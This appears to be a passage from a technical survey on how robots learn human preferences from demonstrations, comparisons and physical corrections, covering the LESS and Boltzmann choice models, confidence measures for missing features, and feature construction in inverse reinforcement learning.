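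These tests treat the control figure as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. If we compare log odds and include the uncertainty in that figure, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction (p ≈ 0.08) and 0.6 from the LESS prediction. The study therefore favours LESS, but more weakly than the published p-value suggests.

Setting the densities by hand also means that the study didn't test the similarity formula or the choice of σ, only whether people treat three similar paths as roughly one option. The observed 41% would fit a pairwise similarity of about 0.65. It would fit equally well if the paths counted as identical but the correction were weaker, with the model dividing by density raised to a power of about three quarters. With 37 people, the study can't separate these explanations. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice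 Sets* (2018) lets the strength of this kind of overlap correction vary, whereas LESS in effect fixes the power at one.

Both models predicted that people would choose the three right-hand paths equally often, but participants somewhat preferred the one that ran along the right-hand edge for longest. Bobu and colleagues suspect that a feature missing from the models, such as distance from the obstacle, explains this preference.

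### How density changes what the robot infers

LESS also changes what a robot learns from a demonstration. Suppose β is 1, the three routes that go right have identical features, and the robot gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses about the four routes. Either the person gets 1 unit of reward for going right and none for going left, or the reverse.

The Boltzmann model raises the probability of "prefers left" to 0.81 if the person demonstrates the left route, but raises "prefers right" only to 0.63 if they demonstrate a right route. LESS gives 0.73 in both cases. Bobu and colleagues say the Boltzmann model over-learns from demonstrations in sparse regions of feature space and under-learns from those in dense ones.

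This tendency has exceptions. The density around the demonstrated route is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels in the Bayesian update, and the two models differ only in the total over all the alternatives. Suppose one hypothesis rewards an isolated route and a separate group of ten identical routes, and the other rewards only one route elsewhere. If the person demonstrates the isolated route, the Boltzmann model raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.55, and LESS raises it to 0.67. Here the Boltzmann model under-learns from a sparse region because the first hypothesis also made the ten other routes attractive.

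Bobu and colleagues compared the models on a larger scale by simulating people teaching a robot in a grid world with two objects, which the person might want the robot to approach or avoid. They used eight true rewards with 150 random seeds each, producing 1,200 sets of demonstrations from simulated people who followed LESS and 1,200 from those who followed the Boltzmann model. The robot then interpreted every set with both models.

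When the robot's model matched the simulated people's, the true reward had a higher posterior probability and was more often the most probable one (p < 0.001 for both). This is expected, since Bayesian inference should do better on average with a correct model of how the data arose than with a wrong one. The choice of model therefore matters, but the simulations can't show which model real people follow, so the case for LESS still depends on the online study.

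Two sets of demonstrations show how the models can disagree. In one, the simulated person's routes lay in a dense region. LESS gave the true reward a high probability, while the Boltzmann posterior was spread over several rewards. In the other, the true reward was to avoid both objects, but two of the demonstrations passed fairly close to the lower one and lay in a denser region than the rest. LESS split its probability between "avoid both objects" and "avoid only the upper one". The Boltzmann posterior depended mostly on the demonstrations in the sparser region and gave a high probability to avoiding both. This was correct only by luck, because if the two routes near the lower object had been the ones in the sparser region, the Boltzmann posterior would have given the wrong reward an equally high probability.

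### Twelve people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real seven-joint robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Each person gave demonstrations for three tasks: keeping the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from their own body. For each task, the robot had a feature for the relevant distance, a feature for one of the other two distances, and an efficiency feature.

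Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the study measured consistency instead of accuracy. The robot's posterior can depend on which trajectories it samples for the denominator. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories. For each demonstration, they summed the KL divergences between the ten posteriors at each size. A lower total means the posterior depends less on the sample.

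In the laptop task, when samples contained 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, LESS was significantly more consistent (p < 0.001 for each). With 300 or 1,000, there was no significant difference. The table task showed a similar trend. In the body task, the models differed significantly only with 1,000 trajectories, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that those demonstrations were more ambiguous.

When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations for a task, the Boltzmann model was instead more consistent. In the laptop task, its advantage was clearest with the smallest samples and shrank as the samples grew. They attribute this to over-learning. Among 12 demonstrations, at least one is likely to lie in a sparse region, and that one then dominates the Boltzmann posterior whichever sample the robot uses. They don't settle whether LESS is also less accurate here, or whether the Boltzmann model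 is preferable given enough varied demonstrations.

Consistency is a weak substitute for accuracy in both analyses. A robot that ignored the demonstrations and always returned its prior would be perfectly consistent. Larger samples make the Boltzmann posteriors agree with each other, but not necessarily with the truth. If the sampling method produces three right routes for every left one, it will do so whether it draws ten trajectories or 1,000, and the robot will reliably reach a conclusion that depends on that ratio.

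### When people notice similarities the robot can't measure

Because similarity depends on features, an incomplete feature list can affect LESS even when the reward formula is correct. Bobu and colleagues tested this in another simulation. The simulated people followed LESS with two additional features, a route's average x and y coordinates. These affected which routes the people treated as similar but not the reward. The robot had neither feature and interpreted the demonstrations with LESS or the Boltzmann model.

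LESS still did better, both in the probability it gave to the true reward and in how often it picked that reward (p < 0.001 for both). However, the simulated people followed LESS, so the LESS robot had an advantage regardless of the missing features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether LESS is unaffected by the missing features or only benefits from this match. They also didn't test a robot using LESS with the complete feature list, which would have shown how much the missing features affected its performance.

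The left-right example shows how both explanations could apply. Suppose people notice small differences among the right routes, so that the pairwise similarity is 0.5 and they go left 40% of the time. A LESS robot without the relevant feature treats the right routes as identical and predicts 50%, which is closer than the Boltzmann prediction of 25%. If the similarity were below 0.4, the Boltzmann prediction would be closer. Bobu and colleagues describe an extreme case, which they expect to be rare in practice, in which a feature the robot lacks separates every option. People whose choices follow LESS would then behave almost as the Boltzmann model predicts, and Boltzmann inference could be better.

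The missing coordinates may also have been fairly easy to do without. A route's distances from the two objects depend on where it runs, so the robot's features probably captured much of the similarity that average position would have added. Because the coordinates had no effect on the reward, the true reward was still in the robot's hypothesis space. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when the robot lacks a feature that people care about. A robot lacking such a feature would have the wrong reward and could also mistake very different options for duplicates. Two routes at the same distance from the laptop would look alike to it even if one passed close to the person's face.

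Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could measure similarity without features by comparing trajectories waypoint by waypoint. Someone would still have to decide whether to compare joint angles or gripper positions, and how much each should count.

### When the robot measures differences people ignore

The opposite fault, giving the robot extra features that people ignore, remains untested. The robot can learn to leave such a feature out of the reward, but LESS has no way to remove it from the similarity measure. For example, the distance to a marker pen can have a reward weight of zero and still make LESS treat two routes as different when a person considers them the same. More demonstrations don't help, because the robot learns only the reward weights from them.

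Suppose people treat the three right routes as one option and go left half the time. If the pen feature separates all three, LESS predicts that people go left 25% of the time and loses its advantage over the Boltzmann model. An extra feature can also make LESS worse than the Boltzmann model. Suppose the pen feature has a large range, which leads the robot to choose a larger σ. The left route and one right route are equally far from the pen, while the other two right routes are far from them and from each other on this feature. With the larger σ, the left route and that right route count as identical, so the densities are 2, 2, 1 and 1. LESS then gives the left route a probability of ½ / (½ + ½ + 1 + 1), or 17%.

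Correlated features cause a milder distortion. If an apple is right beside the laptop, the list effectively includes the same distance twice. This doubles the squared difference and therefore squares the similarity. With σ unchanged, a pairwise similarity of 0.5 based on laptop distance becomes 0.25, and the predicted share for the left route falls from 40% to 33%.

A simulation could test this by reversing the experiment with the hidden coordinates. The simulated people would judge similarity by a short list of features. One robot would use LESS with the same list, another LESS with extra features added, and a third the Boltzmann model. Comparing the first two robots would show how much harm the extra features do, and comparing the second with the third would show whether LESS was still worth using. The researchers should vary the number of extra features, their range, and their correlation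 with the real ones, and run each condition both with σ fixed and with σ chosen again. Half of the simulated people should follow the Boltzmann model, to separate the effect of the features from the advantage a robot gets when its choice model matches the people's. Measuring the true reward of the trajectory each robot chooses would also help.

An experiment like the online study, which kept all the good paths the same colour, could test whether people ignore a feature. One group could see the three right-hand paths in one colour, and another could see each in a different colour. If people ignore colour, about the same share should go left in both groups. A LESS robot with a prominent colour feature would predict that the share going left falls from about 47% to 23% when the colours differ. About 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting this fall. The same chance of detecting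 a fall from 50% to 40% would require nearly 400 per group, about ten times the number who saw the three right-hand paths in the online study.

### Later work on near-duplicates

No one seems to have tested LESS directly since 2020, and researchers have continued to use the Boltzmann model. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes the model as still widely used despite its shortcomings, and proposes an alternative to address a different fault, which is that it cannot capture people who are systematically suboptimal. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) also uses the Boltzmann model to help a robot arm learn from people.

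The closest later work is about training language models. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method, which fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons, is not robust when the answers people compare include near-copies. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a robust method must give an answer and its near-copy almost the same reward, and adding the copy should barely change the rewards of the other answers.

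Their problem has a different source from the one LESS addresses, because near-copies don't add terms to the denominator when only two answers are compared. If a single annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, enough comparisons of every pair will recover the right rewards, even with near-copies. Near-copies cause errors when people disagree and no single reward function fits their choices, because the fitted rewards then depend on how often each answer wins on average. If answer A beats B 80% of the time and C 40% of the time, its average is 60%, but adding a near-copy of C lowers it to about 53%.

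A robot with a missing feature has the same problem, because none of its hypotheses fits the person's answers either. The cup robot that could choose only between laptop weights of 2 and 0 settled on 2 if more than 72% of the answers favoured the route farther from the laptop. Ten near-copies of one scene could push the share above 72%.

Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to alternatives that resemble many others, much as LESS does, and prove that this makes the learned rewards robust to near-copies. They tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, and found that near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than theirs.

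Their proof assumes that everyone gives similar rewards to alternatives that are close under the chosen distance measure. A robot's feature list can break that assumption. If the list omits distance from the person's body, the robot can treat a route past the person's face and one across the table as near-copies and give both less weight, even though the person strongly prefers one. Learning the similarity measure from people's judgements would avoid relying on the designer's list, but it requires a different kind of data from them.

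## Detecting that the feature set cannot explain the person

A robot that only compares its hypotheses with each other will settle on the least bad one, even if all of them are poor. To detect that they are all poor, it needs a measure of how well its best hypothesis explains what the person does. The first-order check by Milli and colleagues is one such measure, for a robot that takes orders. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification*, Bobu and colleagues propose another, situational confidence, for demonstrations and corrections. It uses the rationality parameter β, which is already part of the Boltzmann model.

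### Inferring the weights and β together

Most methods fix β in advance, as an assumption about how careful people are. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot infer it along with the weights θ. If the person's true reward is among the robot's hypotheses, their behaviour should look fairly close to optimal under that hypothesis, and a high β will fit. If the true reward is missing, the behaviour will look haphazard under every θ, and a low β will fit best. The robot therefore keeps a probability b for every pair of θ and β, and updates it after each input:

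b′(θ, β) ∝ P(input | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

β and θ can be estimated separately only if θ has a fixed length, because choices depend only on their product. Otherwise, a careful person with small weights could be indistinguishable from a careless one with large weights. When θ has length one, it describes only the direction of the person's preferences, and β describes how closely their behaviour follows that direction.

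The earlier cup robot measures only laptop distance, while the person cares only about distance from their body. With one feature, θ can only be +1 (farther from the laptop is better) or −1 (closer is better). In this example, β is either 2 or 0.1, and all four pairs of θ and β start out equally probable. The robot sees the same five choices as before. The first three take the cup one unit farther from the laptop. Someone then moves the laptop, and the last two choices take the cup one unit closer to it.

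| θ | β | Probability after three answers | Probability after five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| +1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

After three answers, the robot was fairly sure that the person wanted to protect the laptop and followed that preference closely. After five, the low β has a total probability of 85% and is the more probable value under both directions. The robot has also lost most of its confidence about which direction is right.

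For a real robot arm with three features, Bobu and colleagues used 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, for a total of 171 pairs. The meaning of a given β varies between settings, so they suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to decide what counts as low.

### What the robot can do when confidence is low

The robot can signal a problem when the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. If it is working jointly with someone, such as carrying an object together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask for clarification. If it is working alone and the person only occasionally pushes it, it could ignore the push and continue. Ignoring the person protects what the robot has learned, but is a risky default because the missing feature may be the distance between hot coffee and someone's face.

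The robot can also minimise the expected cost over all pairs of θ and β without using a threshold. At β = 0, every θ makes the input equally likely, so if all the probability is on β = 0, the posterior for θ equals the prior. As higher values of β become more probable, the input affects the posterior more. In another version, the robot multiplies each hypothesis's cost by its β, which gives priority to the parts of the task it is most certain about.

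All of these responses leave the feature list unchanged. Bobu and colleagues mention switching to a richer hypothesis space when confidence is low, but only as future work.

### Four cases with demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf down to a table, across a laptop. The robot always had the same three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The instructions to the demonstrators changed between cases, and in one case the starting position did too.

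When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. This was an easy case, because the laptop penalty stops at a set radius and any path outside it satisfies the feature completely. The other two demonstrations came too close to the laptop, which was enough to lower the most probable β from 100 for one of the good demonstrations to about 1 for all 12 combined. Combining the demonstrations still made the robot more certain of the correct weights.

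When people instead kept the cup away from their own body, the robot had no suitable feature. As it should, the method spread probability over all 19 weight vectors at the lowest values of β, and combining the demonstrations made low confidence even more probable.

The third case had the same instruction but a different starting position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop. For one of these paths, the robot was highly confident that the person cared only about the laptop. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop, and one such path gave low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence was low overall, though slightly higher for the laptop hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues regard both inferences as reasonable, because the robot either finds a substitute feature that lets it do the task or detects that its features don't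 explain the demonstration. But a substitute works only while the laptop and the person stay where they are, and high confidence gives the robot no reason to check.

In the last case, the robot had the right feature but still struggled. People were keeping the cup close to the table, and the feature added up the cup's height at every waypoint. Suppose the cup starts 50 cm up and the path has six waypoints. Lowering it by 10 cm at a time gives 50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 0 = 150, while dropping it immediately gives 50. The lower total counts as better, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot treated their demonstrations as poor attempts. More data helped in this case. One demonstration gave no clear answer, but all 12 together pointed to the correct weights with reasonably high confidence.

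These cases show how the posterior behaves, but Bobu and colleagues did not set a threshold and count how often the flag would have been right. The method's false alarm rate and the share of missing features it would catch are therefore unknown.

### Scaling down a correction

The full update over pairs is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues first estimate β from how efficient the push was:

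β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot measures only distance to the table, and someone pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. The squared force is 25, but a push of 3 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much with a squared force of 9, a difference of 16. For a push of 3 downwards and 1 sideways, the difference is 1, so β̂ is sixteen times as high. The sideways force in the first push suggests that the person wanted something the robot doesn't measure.

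The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the correction. To make this possible, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, and fitted one distribution of β̂ to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones. The standard update and their version are:

standard: θ′ = θ − α (Φ(deformed) − Φ(planned))

scaled: θ′ = θ − α p (Φ(deformed) − Φ(planned))

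The standard update is the same as the earlier rule for corrections, except that the bent plan is labeled "deformed" and there is a minus sign because these weights describe a cost. In the full version, p also depends on how well the new weights fit the change in features, so the robot has to solve for θ′ numerically.

Suppose a person turns a tilted cup upright and accidentally lowers the arm, reducing the total table distance by 2 units. The robot has a feature for table distance but none for the cup's angle. With α at 0.1, the standard update raises the penalty weight on table distance by 0.2, although the person had no preference about height. If p is 0.1, the scaled update raises it by only 0.02. When Bobu and colleagues ran an example like this, the standard update kept changing the table weight and the arm's path oscillated. The scaled update kept the path smooth but could not teach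 the robot to hold the cup upright.

Before using the method live, the researchers tested β̂ on recorded pushes from another 12 people. Each person tried to change one thing, either the arm's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the cup's angle. The researchers then recalculated β̂ as if the robot had been given different subsets of features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = .0017). When the robot lacked that feature, β̂ was close to zero, but the pushes still noticeably changed the features it did have, so a robot using the standard update would have learned from them. When the robot had the feature, β̂ varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others.

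### The correction study

Bobu and colleagues compared the two updates in a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants first saw the faulty trajectory and the one they should teach. The main measure was regret, the difference between the features of the ideal trajectory and those of the trajectory the robot followed.

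When the robot lacked the feature, the scaled update led to significantly lower regret (p = .001) and the weights took a shorter path during learning (p = .0025). When the robot had the feature, neither regret (p = .9991) nor path length (p = .1584) differed significantly. The researchers had predicted that the scaled update would be no worse in these tasks. The results are consistent with this prediction, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove it, particularly with 12 people. Testing it properly would require setting in advance how large a loss counts as worse.

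Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update (p = .0046). They did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task (p = .348) or at understanding what they wanted (p = .46). These results are plausible because the method limits the damage from a missing feature but does not supply the feature.

The robot also benefited from being calibrated on the same kinds of correction it met in the study. The assumed spread of feature changes in unexplained pushes must also be set carefully, because if it is far too small or far too large, the scaled update turns back into the standard one. Bobu and colleagues could not automate this calibration, so a robot in a new home, with different features and people, would probably need new recordings of corrections whose purpose is known.

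### Correcting one feature at a time

A person can also change a feature by accident when the robot has every feature it needs. The method that Losey and colleagues tested for this, which updates one weight per push, first appeared in a 2018 conference paper by Bajcsy and colleagues. It starts from how the features of the planned trajectory would change if the robot adjusted only weight i:

Jᵢ = ∂Φ(planned) / ∂θᵢ

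A perfect correction of that weight would change the features in the direction of Jᵢ, so the robot picks the i whose direction best matches the push. These derivatives are too slow to calculate in real time, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature. The robot then only has to update the weight of the feature that changed most. The features need comparable scales for this comparison to be fair.

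In their study of 12 people, the method's effect on the final reward depended on whether one weight or both were wrong, but its effect on learning along the way was more consistent. Updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction for the cup's angle and height (p < .0001 for each), and participants felt they had less to undo. The method had no significant effect on how long or how hard they pushed. The researchers had told participants which method the robot was using, which may have affected their pushes and ratings.

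When a feature is missing, this method must still attribute the push to one of the features it has. Suppose a person moves the cup away from their body, which changes laptop distance by 0.3 and table distance by 0.1. The robot will leave the table weight unchanged and apply the whole correction to the laptop weight. This avoids a wrong update to the table weight, but the larger error, in the laptop weight, remains. Situational confidence lets the robot learn little from the push, and Bobu and colleagues combine the two ideas by estimating β̂ separately for each feature.

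Both methods interpret each push by itself. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead learns from several pushes together. This could matter when someone accidentally tilts the cup while lowering the arm and then straightens the cup, because the second push makes sense only in light of the first.

### What low confidence leaves open

A low β means the listed features predict the person's behaviour poorly, but it doesn't identify which missing feature would predict it better, because the calculation includes only features the robot already has. In the five comparisons above, the person would have given the same answers whether they were protecting their body, a plant beside them or a phone in their lap.

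Low confidence also doesn't distinguish a missing feature from human error. The Boltzmann model treats everything it can't explain as noise, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a flawed hypothesis space from a flawed Boltzmann model. If someone wants the cup lower but pushes clumsily, β̂ will be low even though the robot has the right feature. Confidence can also be high when a feature is missing. If a person pushes the cup straight down because it blocks their view of the television, the push is an efficient way to reduce table distance, so the robot will confidently learn that they care about the table.

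Irrelevant features cause a different ambiguity. With θ fixed at length one, a β of zero predicts the same choices as setting every weight to zero, so the robot can't distinguish a person whom its features fail to explain from one who is indifferent to all those features. If only some of the features are irrelevant, the robot usually detects no problem, because a θ that gives them zero weight explains the person well and β is therefore high.

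Extra features can hide a missing feature here, as they can in the check by Milli and colleagues. The flag requires a low β under every θ, so a single θ that fits the input well prevents it. Adding a feature keeps every old hypothesis, with zero weight on the new feature, and introduces new ones. For the same inputs and the same set of alternative trajectories, adding features can therefore remove a flag but never create one. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for expressive hypothesis spaces, where some hypothesis can explain almost any single demonstration.

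Their remedy is more data, varied enough that no wrong hypothesis can fit all of it. In the cup example, the robot's confidence collapsed only because someone moved the laptop. A thousand more answers with the laptop in the same place would have made the robot nearly certain of the wrong preference.

### Finding the features that teaching left unclear

Detection methods from 2026 address a narrower problem, in which the right feature is on the list but the person taught it badly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β and estimate from the demonstrations which β values are close to zero. The total for laptop distance, for example, should be similar across demonstrations if the person consistently attends to it and vary widely if they don't.

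How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so the robot needs a baseline for each one. Merker and colleagues simulate people who attend to each possible subset of features, and record how much every feature varies when a person attends to it and when they ignore it. The robot then calculates how well each subset accounts for the variation in the real demonstrations, and picks the most probable one. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. The calculation also assumes that the features' variances are independent given which features the person attended to, which Merker and colleagues concede is often untrue.

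A feature that the person doesn't care about will also vary widely. Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model to remove features that seem irrelevant to the task before the robot looks for unclear ones. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask whether the feature matters at all, which would deal with indifference more directly. The method can't identify a missing feature, because the robot can't measure how much that feature varies. If the person is protecting their body, the robot has no feature for distance to the body, and distance to the laptop varies as a result, the robot will ask about the laptop.

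In simulation, asking about the features the method flagged improved the learned reward faster than asking about random features. But the simulated people followed the same kind of Boltzmann model that supplied the reference variances, which probably made their inattention easier to detect than a real person's.

A study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested the questions but not the detection, because the researchers told the robot which feature was unclear. When the robot named that feature before people gave new demonstrations, the normalised reward rose by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's current behaviour. After watching, participants often misidentified the feature that needed attention, so showing people a fault is not a reliable way to find its cause. Most of the benefit of naming the feature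 seems to have come from giving the other features little weight in those demonstrations, since people were attending to the named one. Without this adjustment, demonstrations given after the robot named the feature lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

Merker and colleagues' follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, uses the same diagnosis to choose pairwise comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the clear features, discards what it inferred about the unclear ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This leaves its uncertainty concentrated on the unclear features, so the most informative comparisons are mostly about them. Across 20 simulated set-ups, this method gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after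 five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. In a study with 12 people, both the adjusted prior and an explanation of what to focus on improved the learned reward (p < .001 for each). The researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis.

The simulations included wrong diagnoses. When the robot flags a feature that the person had taught well, it discards a good estimate and resets the expected weight to zero. It then performs worse than a robot with the correct diagnosis until enough comparisons have replaced the lost information. The robot makes its diagnosis before the first comparison and does not revise it as the answers come in.

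## Why behaviour alone rarely reveals the relevant features

Even when a robot knows that its features explain a person's behaviour poorly, it is hard to work out better ones from the behaviour it has already seen, because any set of demonstrations or comparisons fits many combinations of features and weights.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose one robot weights laptop distance by 2 and body distance by 1, while another weights laptop distance by 1 and the sum of the two distances by 1. Their feature lists differ, but the two rewards give every route the same score in every scene. The harmful ambiguity comes from features that agree in the scenes the robot has seen but disagree elsewhere.

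### Three explanations for the same demonstrations

Suppose a person carries a cup across a table three times, with a laptop at the right-hand edge, and only two routes are possible. The first stays low and goes through the middle. The second is one unit higher and one unit farther left, which also puts it one unit farther from the laptop horizontally. The person takes the second route every time.

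The robot considers three rewards, each with a weight of 2 on a single feature: distance from the laptop, position towards the left side of the table, or height above the table. With β at 1, each reward gives every demonstration a probability of 0.88. Repeating the demonstration therefore doesn't change the rewards' relative probabilities, and if they start out equally probable, each stays at one third. Mixtures fit just as well, for example a weight of 1 on laptop distance and 0.5 on each of the others.

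Other scenes can distinguish between the rewards. The last three columns below give the probability that the person takes route A under each reward, assuming that any difference between the routes is one unit.

| New scene | Route A | Route B | Laptop | Left side | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop on the left edge | Right side | Left side, same height | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| No laptop | Low, left side | High, right side | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
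| Laptop at the back, in the middle | Low, along the front | High, along the back | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The top scene sets laptop against left side, the middle scene left side against height, and the bottom scene laptop against height. If the person takes route A in the top scene, the probability of the laptop reward rises to 0.59, that of the left-side reward falls to 0.08, and that of the height reward stays at 0.33. If they also take route A in the bottom scene, the probability of the laptop reward rises to 0.87.

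But the robot could choose those scenes only because it had the three candidates to compare. If the person is worried about the laptop's charging cable, which moves with the laptop, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion from the same answers. There is always another function of the state that has matched the right one in every scene so far.

### What more environments can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the true reward "fundamentally unidentifiable" from behaviour in one fixed environment, even when the states are fully described. They therefore let the learner choose the environments. If it can impose any rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, it can recover the reward as fully as theory allows in a logarithmic number of experiments.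 If it must pick from a fixed set of environments, choosing the next one greedily is close to optimal.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that observing behaviour in two environments, with different dynamics and discount factors, typically identifies the reward up to a constant, though the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned a system of equations is. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked rank condition for identifying the reward and extends the analysis to rewards that are linear in given features. It also describes when data can produce optimal behaviour in a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous.

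The cup example illustrates a simple version of such a condition. The original demonstrations all have the same feature difference, (1, 1, 1), so they constrain only the sum of the three weights. The top and bottom scenes in the table add the differences (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). The three vectors are linearly independent, so enough answers in these scenes would identify any mixture.

These theorems concern recovering the reward of each state, or the weights of features someone has supplied, which is different from finding the features themselves. Even if a robot learned the exact reward for every position of the cup while the laptop stayed in one place, it couldn't tell whether the person was protecting the laptop or the spot on the table where it stood.

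### Building features from simple parts

Supplying simple components for the algorithm to combine is one way to make the search manageable. The FIRL algorithm, introduced by Levine, Popović and Koltun in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), starts with demonstrations and a large collection of components, and joins the relevant ones with a logical "and". It alternates between finding a reward that accounts for the demonstrations and fitting a regression tree to that reward. The tree supplies the features for the next round.

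They tested it on a simulated highway with two expert drivers, one who avoided speeding in the right-hand lane and one who avoided speeding near police cars. These are the results for the first driver. Maximum Margin Planning (MMP) weights all the supplied features, and MMPBoost adds new features by training classifiers on the supplied ones.

| Method | Mispredicted actions | Distance from expert's feature averages | Average speed |
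|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from one relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |

The irrelevant components overwhelmed MMP and ordinary MMPBoost, whose policies soon slowed to the lowest speed. When MMPBoost started from a single relevant feature, it matched the expert's average speed exactly and mispredicted only 1.2 percentage points more actions than FIRL. But Levine and colleagues saw the resulting policy sometimes speed in the right-hand lane, the one thing the expert avoided.

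FIRL assumes that the expert behaves optimally. When Levine and colleagues later gave it imperfect demonstrations, it learned an overly complex reward that made the expert's mistakes optimal.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also combines components into features, but uses a probabilistic model that tolerates mistakes. It puts a prior called the Indian buffet process on the combinations. In this process, the components are diners and the combined features are dishes. Each diner takes some dishes that earlier diners chose and a few new ones, so the number of features can grow with the data. A sampling algorithm proposes changes to the components, their negations and the weights, and tends to keep those that explain the behaviour well.

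One test used a grid of coloured objects. The true reward was +1 near objects of both a first and a second colour, −2 near the first colour only, and 0 elsewhere. The method produced four features, compared with 21 from FIRL. Two of the four matched the positive and negative regions exactly, but the other two involved a third colour that had no effect on the true reward. In the negative region, the learned weights add up to −18.8 near an object of the third colour and −11.0 away from one. A short, readable list of features can therefore still include an irrelevant one that has a large effect on the learned reward.

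Choi and Kim also used 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, which makes this one of the few tests with real people's behaviour. Their method predicted 86.3% of turns and 48.7% of the distance along each route, compared with 85.0% and 46.9% for a Bayesian method that weighted all the components. The learned features included a strong penalty on hard left turns and a preference for primary streets over highways. Choi and Kim attribute the street preference to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. If so, the highway feature partly reflects trip length, and its weight could be wrong for a drive to another city.

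Both methods need someone to supply every relevant component. They can discover that being near the laptop matters only when the cup is full, but they can't discover that fullness matters if the robot doesn't measure it.

### Learning features with a neural network

Neural inverse reinforcement learning replaces the components with a network like Tien and colleagues' reward models, but fits it to demonstrations. The inner layers compute the features and the last layer combines them, so the robot learns features and weights together. Adversarial versions instead train a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's and derive the reward from that network's output.

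This removes the limit imposed by a list of components but requires more data. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) tested AIRL, a leading adversarial method, on simulated walking and running robots. It earned a true reward of 5,264 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 6,806, and −1,189 on Ant, a four-legged robot, compared with the expert's 1,970. They attribute the weak results to limited training data, since the reward network had 609 parameters to learn.

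A mixed approach keeps the hand-written features and learns only what they leave out. Katz and colleagues trained a small network to compute an extra feature from the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other car. For each driver, they trained the network 40 times on 70 comparisons, kept the five versions that best predicted another 30 answers, and tested these on a standard set of 75. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. Learning more than one extra feature added little because the new features were redundant.

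The learned feature also made the planned driving more personal. Nearly all drivers got almost the same best trajectory with the hand-written features alone. Adding the learned feature produced trajectories that varied and stayed safe for everyone but the driver whose predictions hadn't improved.

The network learned a blend of heading, speed and collision avoidance, which overlapped with the features already on the list. For some drivers it rewarded turning right, and a high weight on the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out. The data determined the total reward reasonably well, but not how to divide it between features.

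The inputs also limited what the network could find. They included the distance to the other car but not whether it was in front or behind, so the network treated both positions alike. When Katz and colleagues added an input based on the gap along the road and the difference in speed, one driver turned out to prefer being in front. The effect of the extra input varied between drivers.

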